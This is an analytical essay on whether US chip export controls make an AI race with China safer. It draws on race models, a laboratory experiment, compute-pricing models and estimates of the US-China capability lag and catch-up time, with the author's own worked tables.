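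The laggard's enmity also affects whether it gambles. When low-tech performance is 0.14, the laggard starts to gamble once its enmity reaches about 0.8. If China's enmity were 0.7 and chip denial raised it to 0.85, China would start to gamble even if its technology were no worse than before. If China's enmity is already close to 1, it may already be gambling.

Stafford and colleagues write that when a laggard is ready to gamble, other countries might make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Applied to chips, this is a case for either selling China more of them or denying it many more, rather than stopping halfway. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both courses and think reducing enmity may work better.

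### How people behaved in a laboratory race

There is a little experimental evidence on whether falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's earlier choices and how far apart they were. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The main analysis covers 338 people.

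The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. At the end of the race, only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

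From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis.

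That analysis showed most clearly that players responded to each other. In the simpler statistical models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each further step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe (a coefficient of −0.296 on being ahead, p = 0.048). This is barely significant at the 5% level, and it is not significant (−0.238, p = 0.113) if the model leaves out what each player did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest instead that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. In the simpler models, which estimate one effect of position for all situations, being ahead is also associated with more Unsafe choices, though not significantly.

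Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so a player's position partly reflects how reckless that player has already been. This is part of why it is hard to isolate the effect of position on the next choice, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their estimates as causal. A better test would slow some players down at random and see whether they became more reckless than the rest. That would also be closer to chip denial, in which an outsider holds one racer back, whereas both players in this experiment always had the same two options.

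The risk also differed from a disaster in a race model because a setback cost only the winner's own earnings. A player who was behind could choose Unsafe without endangering anyone else, and would lose no money by it if the other player still won. A laggard that would itself be harmed by a disaster has more reason to hold back. On the other hand, the players were strangers competing for £2, and a government that sees defeat as a threat to its survival has far more reason to gamble than they did. Governments and companies also decide through committees, over months or years. I would not apply any of the effect sizes to them. The experiment does offer some support for the idea that corner-cutting spreads from one racer to another, in which case a reckless laggard could make the leader less careful too.

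### A laggard with too few chips

A supporter of chip denial can reply that a country with too few chips couldn't catch up even by taking more risks. Stafford and colleagues agree that the overall risk is often lowest when the laggard would have little chance of winning even if it cut corners. The reply is especially plausible for AI if safety tests are as cheap as Astral Codex Ten estimates, because a Chinese laboratory that skipped them all would free up almost nothing for a larger model.

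But some ways of cutting corners need no extra hardware. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He wanted them to be able to act quickly, though he knew this made an accidental nuclear war more likely, and the change required no extra warheads. A government short of chips could similarly give its existing AI systems more authority over weapons or computer networks, with less testing and supervision. Such systems might cause a disaster even if they were well behind the American frontier.

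States also sometimes race when they are far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most countries with the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, have chosen not to risk a race. North Korea went ahead despite its low level of capability, which they attribute to high enmity. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because North Korea could gain a deterrent without finishing first. If second place in AI is also worth having, a shortage of chips may not persuade China to give up.

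Chip denial also has to last, because a laggard that is too far behind to gamble becomes more dangerous as it recovers. Before it draws level, it has to pass through the range in which gambling is worthwhile. Better Chinese chips, smuggling or a change in US policy could start that recovery. A government too far behind to gamble on AI might also gamble elsewhere, such as by making the move against Taiwan that The Cairo Review warns about.

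Stafford and colleagues do not say which position China is in. Judging from their model, that depends on how Beijing ranks a safe American victory against a disaster, how likely a system built with China's present chips is to win a decisive advantage, and how much more dangerous it would be to deploy that system now than after further work. Outsiders can't observe the first directly, and the other two depend on technology that nobody has yet built.

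The behaviour of Chinese developers might indicate how far behind China is. If it were too far back to gamble, its laboratories would probably stop competing at the frontier when they lost access to chips, and use the chips they had for cheaper and more ordinary products. If it were near enough to gamble, they would release their best models after less testing as the gap widened, and the armed forces would adopt AI systems sooner. If it were level with the United States, the laboratories would have less reason to rush, and losing access to chips would make them less careful than before.

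The remote-access rule of November 2026 may allow a comparison between Chinese companies that rent chips abroad and those that own enough at home, because it affects the first group more. If the first group cut its testing by more than the second, that would be some evidence that China is close enough to the US to take more risks when it falls behind. The evidence would not be conclusive, because testing also uses chips and a company might test less just to save them. Faster military adoption of lightly tested systems would be stronger evidence but harder to see from outside.

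## Chips as an input: what raising one side's compute cost does to safety

Safety research runs on the same chips as the rest of AI development. A laboratory that has to pay more for them may spend less on capability, safety, or both. The race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues cannot show which, because their players do not buy anything. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which each player buys computing power, or compute, and decides how to use it. The paper mostly studies discounts, such as those a cloud provider might offer to a favoured developer. Chip denial differs in an important way because it raises the price for one player.

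### What a player gets for its compute

Each player buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Its performance, p, is

p = B × X_p^β.

B is how much performance the player gets from a given amount of compute, and β is how quickly performance grows as the player adds more. At β = 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because neural networks improve with compute in roughly this way in experiments. They assume safety behaves similarly, though they note there is far less research on it.

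The equation for safety gives the odds that the player's system causes no disaster:

odds of safety = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a safety level of 0.8. A and α do for safety what B and β do for performance. The last term is the safety-performance trade-off, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 1, a player that doubles its performance halves its odds of safety unless it also spends more on safety. At θ = 0, a more capable system is no harder to make safe, and below 0 it is easier. Self-driving cars may have a low θ, since few people would buy an unsafe one even if it otherwise drove well.

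Player i's chance of winning is its share of the total performance:

q_i = p_i / Σp_j.

A player with twice its rival's performance therefore wins two times in three, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model the higher score always wins. A player's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if a rival wins safely and −d if there is a disaster, minus the cost of its compute in every case. These payoffs make enmity 1/(1 + d), so enmity is 0.5 when d is 1.

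In their base case, Jensen and colleagues assume that any player's system can cause a disaster. They also solve the model under the assumption that only the winner's system can.

### Dearer compute for everyone

Claim 1 of the paper covers identical players who all face the same price for compute. For them, raising that price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

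Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and suppose θ is 1.5. If a player doubles its compute and splits it in the same proportions as before, the extra safety research multiplies its odds of safety by 2^0.5, or 1.41. But performance also rises by a factor of 1.41, and the more capable system is harder to make safe, which divides the odds by 1.41^1.5, or 1.68. Together, these effects multiply the odds by 2^(−0.25), about 0.84. Odds of 4 to 1 become 3.4 to 1, and the safety level falls from 0.80 to 0.77. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19, and the safety level rises from 0.80 to 0.83.

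The players can also divide their compute differently when its price changes. Jensen and colleagues allow for this in their numerical solutions and find the same threshold.

Whether a worldwide chip shortage would make AI safer depends on θ, which nobody has measured. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off is probably more likely. They cite an experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. That is weak evidence that α and β are close, which would put the threshold near 1, but we can infer little about θ from it.

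In a later model, extra resources can also make a race either safer or more dangerous, but for a different reason. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical level. According to a University of Chicago article, more resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they have room to pursue both aims. When there are many, firms keep racing even if they expect the result to be bad for them, since a disaster caused by another firm would hurt them anyway. A general restriction on compute could therefore be harmful in a race between two laboratories but helpful in one between ten.

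### Dearer compute for China alone

Chip denial raises the price of compute for one player. Claim 2 looks like the paper's most encouraging result for this policy: if one player's compute becomes cheap enough while its rivals' does not, the chance of a safe outcome can be brought arbitrarily close to certainty, provided a disaster would harm the players. The rivals become practically unable to compete, so the favoured player can stop pushing for performance and put its cheap compute into safety.

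Near-total chip denial resembles a heavy compute subsidy for the leader, but it provides only one of the two benefits. The leader can put less effort into performance because its rival is so weak, but its own compute costs as much as before, so safety does not become almost free as it would with the subsidy.

Smaller advantages are less reliable. Claim 3 asks whom to subsidise when one player is better at turning compute into performance (it has a higher B). If every player can cause a disaster, the answer depends on θ:

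- At low θ, subsidising the laggard is better than subsidising the leader. Both players are willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap would push the laggard to cut corners.
- At high θ, subsidising the leader is better. Both players are reluctant to invest in safety, and a wider gap takes some pressure off the leader.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the leader is better than subsidising the laggard whenever θ is above −1, which covers almost every plausible case. But in Jensen and colleagues' example, where the leader has twice the laggard's B and a subsidy halves the price, subsidising nobody is the best policy at high values of θ.

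That last result does not count against chip denial. Subsidizing the leader can do harm at high θ because it adds compute to the race, whereas chip denial reduces it. Doubling China's price gives the same price ratio as halving America's, but both prices end up twice as high as they would under the subsidy. Chip denial is therefore like subsidizing the leader and then raising the price for both sides.

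When the two sides start level, a slight advantage makes one player a little safer and the other a little less safe, and these effects roughly cancel. That leaves the effect of compute being more expensive overall, which Claim 1 describes. A small price rise for one side then raises safety if θ is above α/β and lowers it if θ is below. So mild chip denial is dangerous when capable systems are fairly easy to make safe, because it mainly deprives the laggard of compute it would have used partly for safety.

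The table shows this for a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. The figures come from solving the model with α = β = θ = 0.5, d = 1, A = 7 and B = 1. The figures are not in the paper, and the parameter values are not estimates.

| China's price as a multiple of the US price | Chance that the US wins | US safety level | China's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
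| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 20.5% |
| 10 | 79% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 18.9% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.88 | 0.62 | 14.3% |

Doubling China's price raises the risk slightly, because China's safety level falls by more than America's rises and China still wins 40% of the time. Raising the price tenfold lowers the risk modestly, and most of the reduction comes at even higher prices. The increase in risk in the second row is small, and it disappears if θ is higher. With θ at 1, and A at 2 to keep the starting risk at 20%, tripling China's price lowers the risk to about 19%.

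China's safety level falls with each row of the table. This adds little to the risk of disaster in the last row only because China's system wins one time in ten and is harmless when it loses. If a losing system could also cause a disaster, the low safety level would add to the risk whether China won or lost, although both players would then choose somewhat different safety levels.

Stafford and colleagues' model also has a dangerous middle range, but its laggard switches abruptly from waiting to gambling, and the risk can jump several-fold. Here both sides adjust gradually, and the middle range is much less dangerous. Advocates of chip denial could reasonably find this somewhat reassuring if they think the laggard is mainly deciding how much to spend, rather than whether to deploy a dangerous system early.

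### Fees, quotas and leaks

Modeling the controls as a higher r for China fits their effects so far. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made high-performance compute harder to procure, which raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China. But real controls rarely raise every chip's price by the same factor.

The 25% fee on H200 sales comes closest to a literal price rise. But before December 2025 the H200 could not be sold legally to China, so the decision to allow sales with a fee was in effect a price cut. It moved China part of the way back up from the table's bottom row. If China had already been able to buy the chips freely, and Nvidia had passed on the whole fee, the danger in the table would have risen from 20% to 20.3%.

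The H200 rule also limits how many chips a seller may ship. Unlike a fee, a limit means that once a developer has used up its quota, it cannot buy more compute for safety at any price and must divert compute from work on performance. This trade-off is hardest for the most heavily restricted laboratory, and a laboratory that is trying to catch up has an obvious reason to favour performance.

When buyers have several sources, their behaviour depends on the cost of the next unit of compute from the cheapest one. Suppose a Chinese company can get as many smuggled or rented chips as it wants at twice the normal price. Its r is then 2, however strict the official ban. A policy designed to produce the bottom row of the table would instead produce the second row, which is a little worse than having no controls. If leaks supply only a few chips, the next unit stays expensive and the policy still works.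 The November 2026 rule on remote access may therefore do more than its modest wording suggests, since renting abroad gave Chinese companies a large supply at close to the ordinary price.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three ways to evade controls: smuggling, domestic chipmaking and algorithms that need less compute. According to the essay, as of mid-2025 smuggling was small and Chinese self-sufficiency was years away. In the model, smuggling and domestic chips lower r, while better algorithms raise B, which could be more worrying. With β at 0.5, a laboratory that doubles B recovers all the performance it lost to a fourfold price rise. Its safety research still costs four times as much, unless the new methods help there too, so the laboratory could end up as capable as before but less safe.

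Jensen and colleagues warn against applying intuitions from extreme cases to moderate ones, and say that very large subsidies can be beneficial when smaller ones are not. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, says that safety can be "especially bad" when one player has only a small advantage, since laggards may then catch up by trading safety for performance. For chip controls, this means that evidence for a near-total embargo does not support a partial one. If a government cannot stop chips from leaking through, it may have to justify the controls by their effect at the prices Chinese companies actually pay.

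Which changes to the controls reduce risk also depends on how strict the controls already are. In the example, if they have doubled the price of compute, risk falls whether they are tightened until the price is ten times normal or relaxed until it returns to normal. Someone who thinks the present controls are weak and leaky could therefore use the same model to argue for either change.

### Backing the more careful player

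Some people would support denying China chips even if a longer lead made no laboratory more careful, because they think American developers already take safety more seriously than Chinese ones. That belief is disputed. Claim 4 covers what would follow if one player did take safety more seriously than the other.

Jensen and colleagues define the more safety-conscious player as the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve, that is, the one that believes A is lower. In their example, one player knows that A is 10, while the other believes it is higher and so expects a little safety research to achieve a lot. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the other player is overconfident enough, it is safer to subsidise the player that knows the true value. This makes sense, since a developer that thinks safety is trivial to achieve will use extra compute badly.

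The claim fails when the two players' beliefs are closer together, because subsidising the overconfident player is safer over part of that range. It also fails when losing players can cause disasters. A subsidy for the careful player may lead the careless one to cut corners, which makes the careless player's system dangerous even if that player loses.

The exceptions are even broader if being safety-conscious means fearing a disaster more (having a higher d). Jensen and colleagues find many cases in which it is better to help the player who fears it less. The more fearful player won't give up much safety to compete, so putting it behind does little harm. The less fearful player gives up a lot of safety when it is behind and less when it is ahead.

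An advocate who relies on American caution must therefore assume that Chinese developers think safety costs almost nothing and that their systems are harmless when they lose. If Chinese developers are only somewhat less careful than American ones, pushing them further behind may be the wrong response to that difference. The result also depends on both players wanting to win. A developer that cared only about safety would put any extra compute into safety, so helping it would be much less risky.

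### How much weight the results can bear

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with algebra, so they used a computer to find a Nash equilibrium for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results. This is a reasonable way to study a complicated model, but a claim could fail for parameter values they didn't test.

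In the model, players cannot enter or leave the race. This matters most when controls deny a country nearly all chips, since it might then stop trying to build frontier models altogether or turn to a different technology. Jensen and colleagues say their model probably reflects such situations poorly. Full withdrawal would presumably be safer than anything in the table, but a switch to a cheaper, less tested route to powerful AI might not be.

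The players also know everything about each other, including what each believes about the difficulty of safety. The game has one round, so nobody can stockpile chips, learn from a rival's accident or wait for better safety methods.

The most serious limitation of Claim 2, which appears in a footnote, is its assumption that the prize has a fixed size and performance affects only who wins it. Jensen and colleagues say the claim would not be strictly true if players also valued performance for its own sake, for instance because they wanted advanced AI sooner. A leader with no serious rival would then still have a reason to turn its compute into performance. This is the normal situation for AI companies, which earn revenue from more capable models long before anyone finishes a race. It weakens the case for near-total denial, because the benefit of denial in the model comes from the leader easing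 off on performance once it is safe from competition.

Later researchers have mostly cited the model without testing it. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) list it among earlier work on promoting cooperation. In their own model, two countries choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Gan mentions the earlier model in one sentence, as a study of compute prices and safety subsidies. Neither checks its predictions against how laboratories responded to a real change in chip prices, though the controls since 2022 might make such a test possible.

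Gan's model of two countries does examine partial hardware restrictions, and its results are more favourable. If the leader halts for 12 months to do safety research while the follower carries on at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 29%. If the follower's own research is slowed by a quarter, the leader can halt for 13.5 months instead of 12 before the follower draws level. The risk then falls to 28% if the leader still halts for 12 months, and to 24% if it uses the extra time to halt for longer. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity has about the same effect.

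In Gan's model, however, the follower's safety research proceeds at a fixed rate whether or not it loses chips. Partial denial therefore cannot cause harm by making the follower less careful, as it does in Jensen and colleagues' model. Gan's figures also come from the version of the model in which the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Under those assumptions, a moderate restriction can hardly reduce safety, but most of its benefit still depends on the leader choosing to halt for longer.

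Jensen's summary concludes that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for players who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The same three researchers compare such policies in a follow-up paper, which Jensen summarises in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*. Subsidies that players can spend only on safety research work better than general discounts on compute. Subsidies for players who can certify that they will reach a required level of safety, and penalties for those who fall short, can work better still. Because these subsidies depend on how safe a player will be after receiving them, a player cannot qualify on a good reputation and then use the cheaper chips to race.

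For export licences, this would mean selling chips to a Chinese laboratory on condition that it met a safety standard. The laboratory would then lose compute if it failed to meet the standard, whereas under ordinary chip denial it loses compute whatever it does. But both Beijing and the laboratory would have to let an auditor inspect the laboratory's plans and models. Washington would also have to accept that a careful Chinese developer might catch up, which people who support the controls on military grounds would be unlikely to do.

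## How much lead chip controls buy

US chip controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that they also lengthen the US lead, meaning the gap in AI capability. But a Chinese lab with few chips can still advance by copying American methods.

Three measures of the American lead are easy to confuse. The compute ratio is American computing power divided by Chinese computing power. The capability gap is the difference between the two sides' best models on some scale of ability. The lag is how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. In 2026 the compute ratio was about 16, but the lag was only six or seven months.

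### The compute ratio

The figure of 16 comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP compared the top laboratories on each side and included the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the US has ten times as much total computing power as China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an earlier analysis by a group of forecasters, puts the ratio at five, yet expects China to be only three to six months behind because no single project has a whole country's chips. It estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China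 could therefore pool its existing chips to narrow the gap between the leading projects, which export licences can't prevent.

Alexander cites IFP's projections of how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026, with and without the controls. With the controls and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. That ratio would fall to 10 if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and to about 2 if Washington let Nvidia sell China its advanced chips. These ratios cover one year's additions, so the ratio of total computing power would change more slowly.

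### The capability gap and the lag

The capability gap is hard to judge from scores. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces this figure to Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In March 2026 the top American model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Arena ratings work much like chess ratings, so a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing any model.

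The gap looks ten times as large on a different scale. In late 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 28% below the best American model's 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The American models had improved since March, but most of the difference between the two measured gaps probably comes from the scales.

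Measuring the lead in months is more useful for the safety argument because precautions take months too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch more recently put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Because Epoch dates models by their public release, ChinaTalk's essay adds two months to the gap to account for the models that American laboratories hold back.

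Some shorter estimates compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its earlier estimate was three months. Many leading Chinese models are open, but so are some American ones, and China has closed models too. If an American company released a very strong open model, this lag would shrink even if China had made no progress.

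### Converting compute into months

Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about one to two years. The usual reasoning is that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took, so the lead in months grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, a sixteenfold advantage gives 14 to 29.

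The measured lag is less than half the low end of that range, and adding two months for unreleased models brings it to only about nine months. Alexander can't attribute the difference to copying, because he thinks China can keep its lag to one or two years only by smuggling chips and stealing American advances. Without smuggling and theft, he expects a lag of four or five years.

IFP's conversion fits better. IFP estimates from past progress that a ratio of 16 should produce a lead of about 13 months, or 11 months for each tenfold advantage. It also estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 months through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, almost exactly what Epoch measures.

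The match is a little too neat, because if distillation accounts for the whole difference, nothing is left for published research, cheaper training data or good Chinese engineering. IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments with r1, and ChinaTalk's essay describes such evidence as useful but scarce. The essay instead uses the word "drafting", from cyclists riding in each other's slipstream, because Chinese laboratories benefit from following in several ways. For instance, they can buy training materials for a fraction of what American laboratories paid a few months earlier.

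IFP's conversion allows a rough estimate of how much lead the controls provide. The table applies it to the three projections for 2026, and the last column assumes that drafting always closes half the lead.

| Policy | US compute added for each unit China adds | Lead from compute alone | Lead after drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, no smuggling | 31 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Controls, usual smuggling | 10 | 11 months | 5 months |
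| Nvidia may sell advanced chips | 2 | 3 months | 2 months |

On these figures, controls with the usual smuggling add about four months to the lead, and ending the smuggling would add nearly three more. The full effect would take years to appear, because the ratios would have to persist until new chips outnumbered old ones. The conversion to months could easily be wrong by half. The direction of the effect still supports premise 1, but its size is modest. The controls might provide enough time for safety precautions that take a few months, but not nearly enough for a slowdown of several years.

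Chip controls may also have their largest effect on how many copies of a model China can run, which none of these tests measure. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim, who worked on computing policy at the research institute RAND, compares chips to production lines. A factory with fewer lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many. Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but they did not do so on Epoch's index.

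### How a follower catches up

Catch-up time, which is how long a leader could halt before the laggard drew level, can be much longer than the measured lag. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is the lag, from a forward-looking one, which is how long the laggard will take to reach today's best model. The laggard can learn from the leader's newer models while the leader keeps going, but that help runs out if the leader halts.

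Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The follower makes progress in two ways: through its own research and through diffusion, which is progress from the leader's published, leaked or copied ideas. In the simplest version of the model, its speed is

a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the follower is far behind, it has a lot to copy and diffusion is fast. As it draws closer, diffusion fades, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself.

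If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. After t months it is

(G + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

The quantity δG/a is the ratio of the follower's speed from diffusion to its speed from its own research at the moment the leader stops. When it is close to zero, catch-up time is about the same as the lag. The larger it is, the more the follower has been relying on the leader, and the longer it takes to catch up alone relative to the lag.

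Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The formula produces both only if δG/a is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.13, which means diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. In Gan's full model, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, diffusion supplies 81%.

That 81% has not been measured. It is inferred from two assumed numbers, which Gan describes as illustrative, and it is sensitive to them. With the catch-up time still at 12 months, diffusion would supply 58% of the follower's progress if the lag were eight months and 94% if it were four.

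The actual compute ratio suggests that 12 months is too long. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the chips make research twice as fast. The follower in the calibration does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, which corresponds to a ratio of nearly 60, while IFP's ratio is 16. Gan also reports a follower whose own research is 27% as fast as the leader's, which corresponds to a ratio of about 14. That follower is also six months behind, but it catches up in 9.1 months. If the present ratio is a guide to Chinese laboratories' own research, nine months is the better estimate.

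At the other extreme, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Gan assumes no diffusion for this follower, so it closes a six-month lag entirely through its own research. With some diffusion, it would catch up even faster. Once the leader has stopped, then, a country that needs to copy takes much longer to overtake it than one that can do the research itself. This is the paper's strongest support for premise 1.

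### What fewer chips change

If chip controls cut the follower's compute by three quarters, its own research runs at half speed and δG/a doubles from 3.9 to 7.8. Catch-up time rises from 12 months to about 16. Halving the diffusion rate δ instead has almost the same immediate effect.

The effects of the two policies diverge over time because the gap changes. If the leader advances at a constant speed, v, the gap settles at the size where the follower's speed, a + δG, equals v. The lag is then (1 − a/v)/δ months. The table shows the effects immediately and after the gap has settled. The figures follow from Gan's formulas for constant speeds but do not appear in the paper.

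| Change | Catch-up time at once | Lag after the gap settles | Catch-up time after the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6.0 months | 12 months |
| Follower's compute quadrupled | 8 months | 4.5 months | 7 months |
| Follower's compute quartered | 16 months | 6.8 months | 17 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 16 months | 12.0 months | 24 months |
| Compute quartered and diffusion halved | 24 months | 13.6 months | 34 months |

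Quartering the follower's compute adds five months to the catch-up time but less than one month to the lag. The lag grows so little because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. If diffusion closed 13% of the gap every month, even a follower with no research of its own would never be more than about seven and a half months behind. So chip denial might be working well even though Epoch's measure of the lag has shown no large and lasting increase. This is hard to check, because nobody can observe the catch-up time until a leader halts.

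The value of chip controls also depends on which kind of lead the safety argument needs. If the leader wants time to stop and do safety work, catch-up time is the right measure, and chip denial does quite well by that measure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, the leader's safety level depends on the capability gap, and quartering the follower's compute widens that gap by only 13% here. In that model, the policy would make a disaster more likely if it also raised Beijing's enmity by more than 13%.

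Gan's full model gives slightly smaller gains, because the follower's research keeps accelerating while the leader waits. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds a month and a half. Slowing research by a quarter takes a 44% cut in compute, which is about the share of China's compute that it rents abroad or smuggles in. IFP estimates that rented chips make up nearly a quarter and smuggled ones a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In Gan's model, stopping both completely would therefore give a leader about a month and a half more.

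This calculation's main weakness is that it treats chips and diffusion as separate. A laboratory needs chips to train on another model's outputs, test a method it has read about, or run a stolen model for many users. If chip denial also lowers δ, it lengthens the lead by more than the table shows.

### How much of the diffusion is distillation

If diffusion matters this much, preventing Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, known as distillation, could extend the lead more than withholding chips. Anthropic argues for doing both. It claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in the controls and prevented large-scale distillation. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in these policies. But its estimate agrees with the table in one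 respect, since the lag there reaches 12 months only in the rows where diffusion falls.

Distillation has taken place on a large scale. According to ChinaTalk's essay, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to a single campaign by Alibaba. American laboratories now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of extraction, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the harvested data by 90–99%. It expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and attackers can still collect the code a model writes when its reasoning is hidden.

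Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that the outputs of frontier models give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations. If they are right, IFP's figure of 6.5 months is too high. That would not refute Gan's equation, because diffusion includes every idea that passes from the leader to the follower. For example, a Chinese engineer who reads an American paper and improves on it benefits from diffusion that no filter on a model's outputs can stop.

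If Chinese laboratories do more of their own research than Gan assumes, catch-up time is shorter, but chips matter more. With a lag of eight months and a catch-up time of 12 months, cutting the follower's compute to a quarter in the simple model raises the catch-up time to about 18 months, compared with 16 in the original example. People who think distillation matters less therefore have more reason to think denying China chips is effective, provided research still depends on compute.

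### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more efficient

Critics of the controls reply that Chinese labs learn to use computing power more efficiently when chips are scarce. They usually cite DeepSeek. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that DeepSeek claimed to have trained a model that rivalled the best American ones for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a change in architecture.

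Efficiency gains caused by the chip shortage would have to be very large to cancel the effect of chip denial. In Gan's model, a laboratory that loses three-quarters of its compute needs methods that get four times as much from every chip, on top of any improvements it would have found without the shortage. American laboratories would also have to fail to adopt these methods, which is unlikely when Chinese laboratories publish so much of their work.

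Alexander doubts that the shortage has had any such effect. He argues that researchers in both countries were already trying as hard as they could to save compute, and that most claims of superior Chinese efficiency rest on miscounting the chips. He also reports that people who make the argument become less enthusiastic when he asks whether America should handicap its own laboratories to make them more efficient. ChinaTalk's essay cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who points out that finding better methods takes experiments, which require compute, so a laboratory with less compute should on the whole discover less.

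This seems right about the total amount of innovation. Scarcity may still change its direction, since a laboratory short of chips will try harder to use compute efficiently than one with plenty. But there is no good evidence that such efficiency gains have offset a large cut in compute. The size of the lag is not evidence either way, because diffusion could produce the same lag.

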